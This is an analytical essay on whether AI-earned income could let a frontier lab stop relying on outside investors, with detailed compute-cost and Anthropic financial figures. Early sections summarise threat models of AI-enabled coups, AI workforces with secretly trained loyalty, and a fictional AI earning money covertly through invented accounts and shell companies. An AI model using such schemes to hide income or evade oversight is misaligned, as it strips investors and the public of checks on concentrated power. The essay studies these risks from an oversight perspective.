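# Whether AI-Generated Income Could Replace Outside Investment in Frontier Compute

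## The question and the terms needed to judge it

Training and running the most capable AI models takes enormous computing power, which the companies that develop them pay for partly with investors' money. The question is whether AI-generated income could replace outside investment in frontier compute, and whether a lab could earn that income without outsiders noticing. *Frontier compute* means the chips, data centres and power used to train and run the most capable models of the day. A *lab* is a company, or a division of one, that develops such models. *Outside investment* is money that people who do not run the lab provide in exchange for shares, or as loans or convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares). Payment for a product does not count. *AI-generated income* is money that AI systems earn through paid services, agents that do work or run businesses, or trading.

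The question comes from a dispute over whether investors could stop a lab's leaders from using their AI in a way that almost everyone else opposed. One side says investors could, because each generation of models needs more compute than the last, investors supply much of the money, and those who disliked the leaders' plans could stop paying. The other side answers that a sufficiently capable AI could earn the money itself.

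That answer gets some of its plausibility from a related argument about staff. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the observation that even dictators need soldiers to obey, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems did those jobs and answered to one person, that person would no longer face refusals. The AI systems' loyalty might be open, or a lab's chief executive might secretly have it trained in. A few people might also keep the strongest capabilities for themselves. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Whoever runs something that large has to persuade all those people that it is at least acceptable, which would be unnecessary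 with an AI workforce.

The claim that leaders will need fewer employees does not establish that they will need no investors, which requires a separate argument. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar write that advanced AI could generate "trillions of dollars in revenues and investments", so they expect outside money alongside earnings. Even in their scenario where a chief executive seizes power with an army of tiny drones, the company first raises trillions from both. They cite rising costs as a reason to expect fewer labs at the frontier, not as a restraint on the people who lead them. In an appendix, they recommend that AI systems in private companies should not help executives undermine the ability of boards or shareholders to oversee them, which would be useful only if shareholders still had some influence by then.

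Automation that weakens the staff's hold on a chief executive could instead leave the investors' hold intact, or tighten it. According to a LessWrong post also titled *Extreme power concentration*, as AI replaces workers, leverage passes from labour to the owners of capital, who include a lab's investors. The post adds that competition may push the gains from AI away from the labs, towards hardware makers or the businesses that use the models. Which capitalists win doesn't matter for the post's purposes, but it matters a great deal here because a lab can only pay for compute with income that it keeps.

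The stakes are higher if little else restrains the leaders. Davidson said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that the chief executives of AI companies face few effective checks in practice.

### Two origins of the idea

The hope that AI would fund itself predates the products labs now sell. In spring 2019, Connie Loizos interviewed Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, at a live event (*Sam Altman in Conversation with StrictlyVC*, May 2019) and asked how the company would make money. Altman replied that it had never had any revenue, had no current plans to make any and had no idea how it might one day do so. It had made investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would "ask it to figure out a way to generate an investment return". When the audience laughed, Altman said they could laugh, but he believed this would happen. Merchant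 (2024), in *AI Generated Business*, quotes the exchange as evidence that OpenAI had no business model before its first popular products. On Merchant's account, the company and its rivals then developed business models in a hurry to cover growing compute costs and pacify investors.

Altman's remark, which people sometimes joke about as a plan to do without a business, described a plan that relied on investors. They would pay first, the lab would build the system, and the system would then earn their return. Altman did not suggest that the AI would pay for its own construction, and a few months later he was talking about raising much more. In October 2019, *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (Vanian, 2019) reported that OpenAI regarded Microsoft's $1 billion investment as small compared with what the work would require.

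The only version in which the investors really do drop out is fictional. The physicist Max Tegmark (2017) opens *Life 3.0* with the story of the Omega Team, a secretive group inside an AI company. On a Friday morning the team switches on Prometheus, an AI that is good at programming other AIs, and by nightfall it has redesigned itself enough times to start earning money. It starts on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, such as transcribing audio. Prometheus can do about half the categories of task. The team rents computers from Amazon, runs the work through thousands of accounts under invented names, and earns more than two dollars for every dollar of rent. Customers pay after about eight hours and the team reinvests everything, so the money doubles three times a day.

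Growth then stops because the team begins to run out of tasks and finds that it cannot earn more than about a million dollars a day without drawing attention. That is enough to end its "awkward cash requests to the chief financial officer", which is what freedom from funders means in this story. The team next considers the stock market but decides against it, partly because of new rules on derivatives and partly because selling its own products would pay better. Computer games look lucrative but might let Prometheus escape, so the team settles on a media company that sells animated series made by the AI. Within three months it takes in over $100 million a day. In Nautilus' *The Last Invention of Man*, an extract from the book, the team then hires engineers to build data centres around the world, which it holds through shell companies.

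A story is not evidence, but this one is unusually careful about what limits the income. The income stops doubling because of the size of one marketplace and the fear of discovery, even though the AI keeps improving. The rest of the company paid for the cluster on which Prometheus first ran, using money it earned by selling ordinary AI products. The sums are also small by the standards of the real industry. The team's marketplace earnings of a million dollars a day come to $365 million a year. Forethought cites a 2024 estimate, by Cottier and colleagues, that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027, which is nearly three years of those earnings. The media company earns far more, about $36 billion a year, but it would still need five and a half years of revenue to pay for $200 billion of data centres, and the report forecasts that such projects will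 cost hundreds of billions or more.

### The accounts of an invented lab

Arguments about AI money often go wrong because people compare different kinds of figures. A small made-up lab, Alder, shows the differences, with figures in millions of dollars.

| Alder's accounts | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 400 |
| Compute expense | 80 | 200 |
| Salaries and other costs | 40 | 80 |
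| Cash from operations | −20 | 120 |
| Capital expenditure | 30 | 0 |
| Free cash flow | −50 | 120 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | 1.25 | 2.00 |

*Compute expense* is what a lab pays in a period for the computing power it uses, most of it rented. *Capital expenditure* is spending on things that last for years, such as chips and buildings; in Year 1 Alder buys $30 million of servers. *Free cash flow* is cash from operations minus capital expenditure. It is the most useful figure here because it shows how much money must come from elsewhere. Reported profit can hide this. If Alder spreads the cost of the servers over five years, it charges only $6 million of it to Year 1 and reports a loss of $26 million, even though it paid out $50 million more than it received.

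*Annualised revenue* is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. If Alder took in $12 million in December of Year 1, it could announce annualised revenue of $144 million while having collected only $100 million that year. A growing company can honestly report the higher figure, but it can't pay bills with the $44 million it hasn't collected.

A *purchase commitment* is a contract to pay for future computing power, often one that the lab cannot cancel. Suppose Alder signs one in Year 1 for $200 million of compute a year, for five years from Year 3. Alder has then committed $1 billion on revenue of $100 million, and none of that $1 billion appears in the Year 1 column. Alder can meet the commitment because its sales happen to quadruple. If they had stayed level, it would have owed twice its revenue every year for compute alone.

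*Revenue per dollar of compute* is revenue divided by compute expense in the same period. A company can have a figure above 1 and still lose money, because revenue must also cover other costs. In Year 1, Alder's figure was 1.25, which left $20 million after compute to cover $40 million of other costs. It needed 1.5 to break even on operations.

Alder makes money by Year 3, but it may still need investors, depending on how fast it has to grow. The *self-funded growth rate* is the fastest yearly growth in computing capacity that a lab can pay for from its own profits. If Alder spends all of its $120 million profit on renting more capacity at the same prices, it can add 120/200, or 60 per cent. If it must double its capacity to stay at the frontier, it needs another $200 million and is $80 million short, at least until the new capacity brings in revenue. Buying the machines would widen the gap,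 since a buyer pays for several years of use at once.

### Whose money it is

Alder covers its $50 million gap in Year 1 with outside money, selling $35 million of shares and borrowing $15 million. Its shareholders are paid only if Alder does well and may accept years of losses, while its lenders expect repayment on a set date and will look closely at whether its income is steady.

The suppliers form the layer beneath them. Alder rents its compute from another invented company, Birch, which spent $300 million of its own and its backers' capital on a data centre before Alder paid any rent. That spending doesn't count as outside investment in Alder, and Alder's accounts show only a yearly bill, but without it Alder would have no compute to rent. A firm can also be both a funder and a supplier. Merchant describes Microsoft as providing OpenAI with $10 billion in funds and cloud computing.

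So "replacing outside investment" can mean different things. An extra $50 million of AI-generated income would let Alder do without new shareholders and lenders in Year 1. To do without Birch's capital as well, Alder would have to find $300 million up front. It would still have to buy the chips. The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration* points out that running AI at scale depends on a handful of companies, including Nvidia, which designs the leading chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines TSMC uses. A lab's suppliers would therefore know roughly how much it was buying, even if it had no shareholders to answer to.

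### Where the income could come from

Services are the familiar source of income. Customers pay to use a model, by subscription or by usage, and these payments make up all of Alder's revenue in the table. Labs already count this money, so it can replace investment only if it grows faster than the compute bill.

Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. They could do jobs for pay, as Prometheus did on Mechanical Turk, or run whole businesses, as it did with the media company. *In-house use* means that a lab runs its best models for its own business instead of selling access to them. This costs the lab revenue, because a chip used for its own business cannot serve a paying customer in the same hour. If Alder could sell an hour of computing for $3 and its in-house business makes $4 from it, the gain from in-house use is $1.

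Trading often comes up in discussions of secret income because it needs no customers. How much it could earn depends on two quantities. The *trading edge* is the average profit per dollar traded, before the trader's own effect on prices. *Price impact* is how far the trader's own orders move the price against them. A trader with an edge of 10 cents per $100 makes $1,000 on a million dollars of trades, before price impact. If the trader's orders are large enough to move the price 10 cents per $100 in the wrong direction, the profit is zero.

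### The tests, in order

Each of these questions needs the answer to the ones before it.

1. What does frontier compute cost, and does the lab or its supplier pay first?
2. How much of that bill do AI companies' present earnings cover?
3. How much could agents add, after subtracting what the same chips would have earned from customers?
4. How much could trading add before price impact uses up the edge?
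5. Is the resulting self-funded growth rate as high as the rate at which frontier compute is growing?
6. Who would see the income, or the spending, if a lab tried to hide it?
7. If the money did come in, what could a lab's leaders do that their investors now prevent?

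## Working out the compute bill and who pays it first

Engineers measure the size of a data centre by the electrical power its computers can draw. For the largest AI sites, the unit is now the gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear power plant. Quartz (2026) reported that the first five AI data centres of that size were due to open in 2026. A lab's compute bill is roughly the price of one gigawatt of capacity multiplied by the number of gigawatts it uses.

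### One gigawatt, bought or rented

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that a gigawatt of server power typically costs $44 billion to build, with $30 billion going to computer hardware and $14 billion to land, construction, and electrical and mechanical equipment. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports other estimates, from $35 billion by the brokerage Bernstein to the $50–60 billion that Nvidia gave investors. Bernstein attributed Nvidia's higher figure to future generations of chips, though Nvidia also has a commercial reason to describe a large market.

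Recent loans point to the middle of that range. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes loans that funded part of the expansion of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips (TPUs) and $15.2 billion for buildings that can hold 1.43 gigawatts of equipment. Per gigawatt, that is at most $34.5 billion for the chips and about $10.6 billion for the buildings, or at most about $45 billion together. The full cost could be higher, since loans don't always cover all of it.

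To get from a purchase price to a yearly cost, one has to spread the price over the life of the asset and add the return that the money could have earned elsewhere. The usual formula is:

yearly cost = price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the yearly return and n is the number of years the asset lasts. At a return of 8 per cent, $30 billion of hardware costs $11.6 billion a year if it lasts three years, $7.5 billion if it lasts five, and $5.8 billion if it lasts seven.

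Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs the large American cloud company that owns and runs it about $8.5 billion a year, including staff, maintenance and taxes. The total is about $13 billion if the hardware lasts only three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. Of the assumptions Epoch AI lists, hardware lifespan is shown to change the total most. It is also hard to estimate, because a chip can become uneconomic long before it breaks. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold while its electrical capacity grew less than tenfold. Computing power per watt therefore nearly doubled, and owners of old chips have to compete with more efficient new ones.

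Electricity is a small part of the cost. Epoch AI assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, servers that run at 71 per cent of capacity, and a further 14 per cent for cooling and other overheads. On those figures, the site uses about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which cost about $600 million, or 7 per cent of the total.

Most independent labs rent their compute under private contracts, so their costs are harder to estimate, but OpenAI's figures give a rough idea. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, which puts the 2025 budget at about $17 billion. Its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during 2025. If it used 1.25 gigawatts on average, it paid about $13 billion per gigawatt, and more if most of the new capacity arrived late in the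 year. That is about 50% more than the $8.5 billion cost of ownership. Some gap makes sense because the owner wants a profit and takes the risk that the chips will become outdated quickly.

### What the companies report

The big technology companies that own most of the data centres spend the most. According to Epoch AI, the world spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year in capital expenditure on AI computing power. The labs' bill is smaller, because the technology companies also build for their own products and for other cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

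The best evidence for a lab's own compute bill comes from Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. It updated them on 2 November in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In *Anthropic, Amended*, the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) highlights the compute and infrastructure expense, which was $9.86 billion in the third quarter, 77 per cent more than in the second. The expense for the first half was $8.945 billion, according to the headline of EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Subtracting the second quarter leaves about $3.4 billion for the first, so the quarterly bill almost tripled from the first quarter to the third.

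Anthropic's future commitments are far larger. In the 2 November version, Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. Eight days later it raised the figure to $900.9 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after 30 September 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045.

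OpenAI has made no such filing. The contract tracker AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion in commitments by OpenAI, based on suppliers' filings and company announcements. About $300 billion of that is with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Two months earlier, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put the total at $750 billion. The two counts roughly agree, but neither is as reliable as audited accounts.

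OpenAI is still signing compute deals. In August it leased a ten-gigawatt campus (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*), and in November it signed for another 457 megawatts over six years (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). At $44 billion a gigawatt, someone would have to raise about $440 billion just to build and equip the campus.

### Why the totals cannot be added

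Suppose a cloud company builds one gigawatt of computing capacity for $44 billion and a lab rents it for five years at $13 billion a year. The cloud company reports $44 billion of capital expenditure. The lab reports a commitment of $65 billion when it signs, and then $13 billion of compute expense each year. All of these figures are for the same machines. Adding the capital expenditure, the commitment and the first year's rent would give $122 billion, although the lab will pay only $65 billion.

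Real contracts can also be double counted. AIStockWire leaves data centre leases out of its main total because tenants often resell the space as cloud computing. This is one reason it counts $671.5 billion for Anthropic, while the company reports $900.9 billion. AIStockWire also counts contracts at their full stated value, even when that value is only a maximum.

Some commitments are also more binding than others. AIStockWire lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable, including deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft under which Anthropic must pay a minimum whether or not it uses the compute. Anthropic can still leave these contracts if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach. For $688 billion of OpenAI's contracts, no public document gives the cancellation terms.

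Anthropic's yearly income is therefore best compared with the $70.7 billion due within twelve months. Headlines often compare a lab's yearly income with $900 billion instead, which is misleading. The $70.7 billion is nearly twice Anthropic's third-quarter spending rate of about $39 billion a year. Its compute expense may differ from that figure, because Anthropic may buy more during the year and may pay for some things before it uses them.

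### Three different bills

How much AI-generated income would have to cover depends on what kind of lab it has to support.

A frontier lab that both trains models and serves them to customers had a compute bill of about $40 billion to $50 billion a year in late 2026, judging by Anthropic's third quarter and OpenAI's budget. OpenAI's bill roughly tripled in a year. Epoch AI, using press reports, puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $6.8 billion, with $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for running models for customers. Anthropic spent more than that total in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Even if it spends no more in the fourth quarter than in the third, its 2026 bill will be more than four times its 2025 bill.

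A lab that did only research would save the cost of serving customers, but that is probably no more than about half of the compute bill. OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and customers in 2025, and Anthropic used about 60 per cent of its compute for research. Anthropic's research share may since have risen. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that serving customers cost the company $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, which would leave up to $6.5 billion for research. (Kahn puts research computing at $9.7 billion, but that is more than Anthropic's entire compute expense for the period, so it must include something else.) If research takes between half and three-quarters of the total, a research-only lab on Anthropic's scale would have been spending $20 billion to $30 billion a year by the third quarter.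 If OpenAI still splits its compute evenly, its research bill for 2026 would be about $25 billion.

This is the most relevant bill for a lab that wants to give up customers and fund itself with what its AI earns by other means. But it is too low, because agents that run businesses or trade also need chips.

The cheapest target is a single large training run. Labs don't usually publish the cost of these runs, but it can be roughly estimated from the price of a gigawatt. At $13 billion per gigawatt-year, a 100-day run would cost about $1.8 billion if it used half a gigawatt and $3.6 billion if it used a full one. These figures are somewhat above the estimate by Cottier and colleagues that the largest run would pass $1 billion by the start of 2027. They found that the cost had grown by a factor of about 2.4 per year since 2016.

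| Bill | Approximate size in late 2026 | Recent growth |
|---|---|---|
| Full lab with customers | $40–50 billion a year | 3 to 4 times a year |
| Research-only lab | $20–30 billion a year | About 3 times a year |
| One large training run | $1–4 billion per run | About 2.4 times a year |

To build a frontier model, a lab has to pay for more than the final run in the last row, though people who say an AI could easily earn enough to train its successor are usually thinking only of that cost. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final runs, and other labs show the same pattern. Large suppliers also want to rent for years. Anthropic's TPU lease runs for five years, and a lab that wanted the chips for only 100 days would have to find someone willing to rent them out for such a short period.

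### Who pays first

Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Other companies were buying the machines and constructing the buildings, with Anthropic's promise to pay rent as their security.

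The TPU deal that Epoch AI describes shows how this works:

1. Anthropic agrees to lease the chips for five years.
2. A company that exists only for this transaction, AI XPV Platform, borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors led by funds that Apollo manages.
3. It buys the chips as they become available, drawing the loan in about 16 instalments over a little more than a year.
4. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and gradually repays the loan.
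5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which benefits commercially when more TPU systems go into use, can take over the lease or have the chips sold. It then covers most of the remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

Investors were willing to lend the last $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support, but at 8.5 per cent, compared with 5.75 per cent on the largest supported portion. Part of the difference is because the unsupported lenders are also last in line for repayment, so Broadcom's promise lowers the rate by at most 2.75 percentage points.

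The buildings are financed in a similar way. At Lake Mariner, one of five sites, the developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75 per cent. A cloud company, Fluidstack, will rent the finished space and supply it to Anthropic, and Google has promised to step in if Fluidstack doesn't pay. In exchange, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares.

Amazon also funds Anthropic directly. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Amazon has invested $8.0 billion through convertible notes and can invest up to $5.0 billion more. It has also offered Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute.

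The loans to AI XPV Platform and TeraWulf, like Birch's capital in the earlier example, are not outside investment in the lab. This makes investors much easier to replace, because AI-generated income would have to cover rent of perhaps $13 billion a year for each gigawatt, instead of $44 billion before the first chip is running. But the arrangement works only while lenders believe the rent will keep arriving for five or ten years. They accepted Anthropic's promise partly because its revenue was visible and growing, and even then they wanted Broadcom and Google to back most of it. A lab with a new and unexplained source of income might have to put up far more of the money itself.

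### Why money does not become compute at once

Anthropic has plenty of cash. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. In November it completed a public offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, raising $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). At $44 billion a gigawatt, the $131 billion would have bought about three gigawatts outright, more than OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025.

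Even so, Anthropic ran short of compute. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion, about half of its compute bill, on short-term purchases. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's admission that these purchases cost "significantly more than comparable compute procured under our multi-year commitments". Anthropic did not disclose how much more, but it named them as one of two main reasons for that quarter's operating loss.

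The shortage arises because labs have to commit to compute before they know how much they will need. They typically arrange it 12 to 18 months before they use it, and often earlier. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company has to commit years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring in, according to EconoTimes. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may not be able to pay. Amodei said Anthropic therefore plans around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile. When growth is much higher, the company has to look for more compute at short notice.

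Chips are one bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. A lab that wants to triple its capacity in that time has to outbid other buyers for a larger share of the supply. Those buyers are often the lab's own suppliers. Anthropic has warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft need compute for their own AI products and could put those needs first (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

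Power is another constraint. A gigawatt of electricity is cheap compared with the chips that use it, but a site needs a large grid connection, a substation and permits before it can draw any. Epoch AI stresses that an empty field is no substitute for a site that already has these, which is why Anthropic and Fluidstack worked with several developers at once. Local politics can also be an obstacle. AIStockWire reported in November that eight Ohio towns had voted to ban data centres above 25 megawatts.

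Construction then takes a year or more. Of the five gigawatt-scale sites that Quartz listed, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis had the shortest schedule, with a target of one gigawatt in 12 months. Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater site to be completed in September 2027, 18 months after the opening of its first phase.

If a lab's AI systems suddenly began earning an extra $10 billion a year, the lab could not turn most of it into new data centres that year. It could pay a premium for the limited compute available at short notice, or it could sign for capacity that would arrive in 2028. If it signed, it would then have to keep the income up until the contract ended.

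The suppliers' own borrowing is the least predictable part. Epoch AI argued in August 2026 that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth, since lenders had found nearly $50 billion for a project that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. That is good evidence that money was available in early 2026, but it comes from one lab, and two very creditworthy companies supported most of the debt. Conditions may have tightened since. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle on course to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026, after which they too would have to borrow or draw on savings. In October Elon Musk wrote that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres, though he is not a neutral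 observer, because his company SpaceX competes with such firms in renting out compute.

Anthropic warns that some suppliers depend on other people's financing, and that without it capacity may arrive late, cost more or not arrive at all. According to Cape Fear Advisors, about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments are subject to such conditions or to a right to terminate, and Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of that after September 2027. Nscale, a specialist cloud company, has promised only its "best efforts" to finance its part, for example. Another supplier, Lambda, will lose $34.9 billion of its contract if it can't secure a lease on the building.

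In the meantime, Anthropic relies heavily on SpaceX and has agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of compute from it through 2029. At full delivery, the rent would be about $3.1 billion a month, close to Anthropic's entire monthly compute bill in the third quarter. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027.

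## Setting the bill against what AI companies earn now

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's customers paid it enough to cover its compute and other running costs and leave several billion dollars in cash. OpenAI was still spending about two dollars for every dollar it earned. Google, Meta and xAI are harder to assess because they can draw on their parent companies' other businesses. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, is the best-known AI developer that has never taken outside money, but it is very small by comparison.

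### Anthropic's cash

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times that of a year earlier. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company collected $3.93 billion in cash from operations and spent $482 million on property and equipment. That left free cash flow of about $3.45 billion, so Anthropic didn't need investors' money to fund those six months.

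Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026) reports $6.569 billion in cash from operations for the first nine months, which implies that about $2.6 billion of it came in between July and September.

Operating profit, which subtracts some costs that involve no payment, was worse. Rijo reports an operating loss of $693 million for the first half, with a loss of about $1.7 billion in the first quarter and a profit of $974 million in the second. In the third quarter, revenue rose to $16.96 billion but Anthropic lost $567 million. The second quarter was the only profitable one of the last seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

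Part of Anthropic's operating cash came from interest, which counts as cash from operations under American accounting rules. The company held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, nearly all of it from investors. At an assumed 4 per cent a year, that reserve would earn about $1.2 billion a quarter, nearly half of the third quarter's operating cash. Customers still covered the running costs, but by a smaller margin than the operating cash total suggests.

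Investors have paid for little of Anthropic's spending so far. Mowshowitz's totals for money raised and money still on hand imply that, over its whole life, the company had spent about $10 billion more than its business brought in, roughly three months of compute at the latest rate. The rest of the money raised was still in reserve, which presumably reassured suppliers the company was asking to sign contracts for five years or more.

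Almost all of the revenue comes from customers paying to use a model, the most familiar kind of AI-generated income. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) divides the nine-month total into $26.3 billion from customers who pay by usage and $6.9 billion from subscriptions. Usage can grow or shrink quickly. Rijo reports that more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, but Kahn points out that these customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic's compute contracts stay in force.

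Customers also pay for much more than the computing they use. On Kahn's figures, serving them took only $2.4 billion of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half, and they paid nearly seven dollars for each dollar of that serving compute. Most of the difference went on research. Without that research, Anthropic might have made an operating profit of nearly $6 billion in those six months. A lab content to keep selling the same models would be very profitable, as people sometimes argue from sums like this, at least until a competitor released a better one. But a lab that stops research soon leaves the frontier, and the question here is how to pay for frontier compute.

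### Why the net loss is so much larger

Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months was $104 billion, about three times its revenue, but almost all of the loss was non-cash.

Most of it comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the holder can exchange for shares. Suppose Alder, the invented lab, borrows $10 million on a note convertible into 1 per cent of the company. If Alder is worth $1 billion, those shares are worth $10 million. If investors later decide that it is worth $5 billion, the shares are worth $50 million. Alder now records a debt of $50 million and reports the $40 million increase as a loss, although no cash has left its account. When the holder exchanges the note for shares, Alder removes the debt from its books.

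A lab with notes like these therefore reports a larger loss the more highly investors value it. In the third quarter, revaluing notes and similar instruments accounted for $21.9 billion of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss. The company said this was because its valuation had risen, according to EconoTimes. Its net loss over nine months consisted of $94.3 billion from revaluations, $1.26 billion from operations and about $8.5 billion from other non-operating items. Mowshowitz argues that the notes have in effect already converted, in which case the charge should largely drop out of future accounts.

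The loss reflects a real cost to the other shareholders, who own less of the company than they would have if Anthropic had sold ordinary shares at today's price. It does not show whether the company can pay for its chips, so the $104 billion is not proof that AI cannot cover its own costs.

### Why low capital expenditure is misleading

The $482 million that Anthropic spent on property and equipment in the first half is more misleading, because it makes the business seem to need hardly any capital. It would build about a hundredth of a gigawatt at $44 billion a gigawatt.

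Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill was equivalent to $39 billion a year. At about $13 billion per gigawatt-year, that would rent three gigawatts. Anthropic probably got somewhat less, because about half of the bill went to expensive short-term purchases. If it was using between two and three gigawatts, other companies had invested roughly $90 billion to $130 billion in the buildings and machines.

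Anthropic's customers repay that capital only gradually, through the rent Anthropic pays. If Anthropic had needed to buy one extra gigawatt itself in the first half of 2026, its free cash flow would have been about minus $41 billion instead of plus $3.45 billion, even though its AI would have earned the same amount.

Lenders are still willing to provide the capital. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed in late October to fund another chip-leasing company for Anthropic, with Broadcom again covering losses.

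But Anthropic has begun to change its approach. Tully describes a "hybrid" strategy in which it sometimes buys the chips itself and equips data centres that others operate. He puts chips and other equipment at around 80 per cent of a data centre's cost, so Anthropic's capital expenditure could rise very steeply. Jay Goldberg, a Seaport Research analyst quoted by MarketWatch, credits the company with using capital efficiently so far but expects the move to test that efficiency.

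### The break-even test

Revenue per dollar of compute can show how close a lab is to paying its own way, provided one also knows its other costs. Call revenue R and compute expense C, and let s be the share of revenue that goes on everything else. Then:

operating profit = R − sR − C

This is above zero when R(1 − s) is greater than C, or, dividing both sides by C(1 − s), when:

R ÷ C > 1 ÷ (1 − s)

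If other costs take half of revenue, the lab needs two dollars of revenue for each dollar of compute. This formula assumes that other costs rise in line with revenue. Alder's Year 1 threshold of 1.5 instead assumed that they stayed at $40 million. If they had grown with revenue, the threshold would have been 1.67. The two methods always agree on whether a lab is making money now, and differ only on how much revenue it needs to break even.

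*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts operating expenses for the quarter at $17.5 billion. Subtracting $9.86 billion of compute leaves about $7.7 billion of other costs, or 45 per cent of revenue. Anthropic therefore needed about $1.82 of revenue per dollar of compute to break even, but it earned $1.72.

However, the other costs included an unusual non-cash charge for a programme in which Anthropic matches its employees' donations. Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the same filing, gives the amount as $1.96 billion. Without the charge, other costs fall to 34 per cent of revenue and the threshold to about 1.51, which Anthropic passed comfortably.

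| Anthropic in 2026, $ billion | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q3 without donation charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| Compute expense | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Other costs | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| Other costs as share of revenue | 64% | 43% | 45% | 34% |
| Threshold | 2.7 | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.51 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | 1.4 | 2.08 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 | 1.4 |

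The first-quarter column is less exact because it comes from subtracting the second quarter from the half-year totals. According to Tully, Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025, so its revenue didn't cover even that cost. Six months later it was earning more than two dollars for every dollar of compute.

Anthropic prefers a more favourable measure, which also excludes share-based pay. On that basis it made $2.46 billion in the third quarter, slightly more than in the second, although the margin fell from 19 to 15 per cent. Share-based pay should be counted here, because staff accept shares expecting to be able to sell them, and a lab that had broken with outside investors might have to pay cash instead. Dina puts personnel costs at $1.71 billion for the quarter, of which $1.1 billion was in shares. The fairest figure is the profit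 of about $1.4 billion in the last column.

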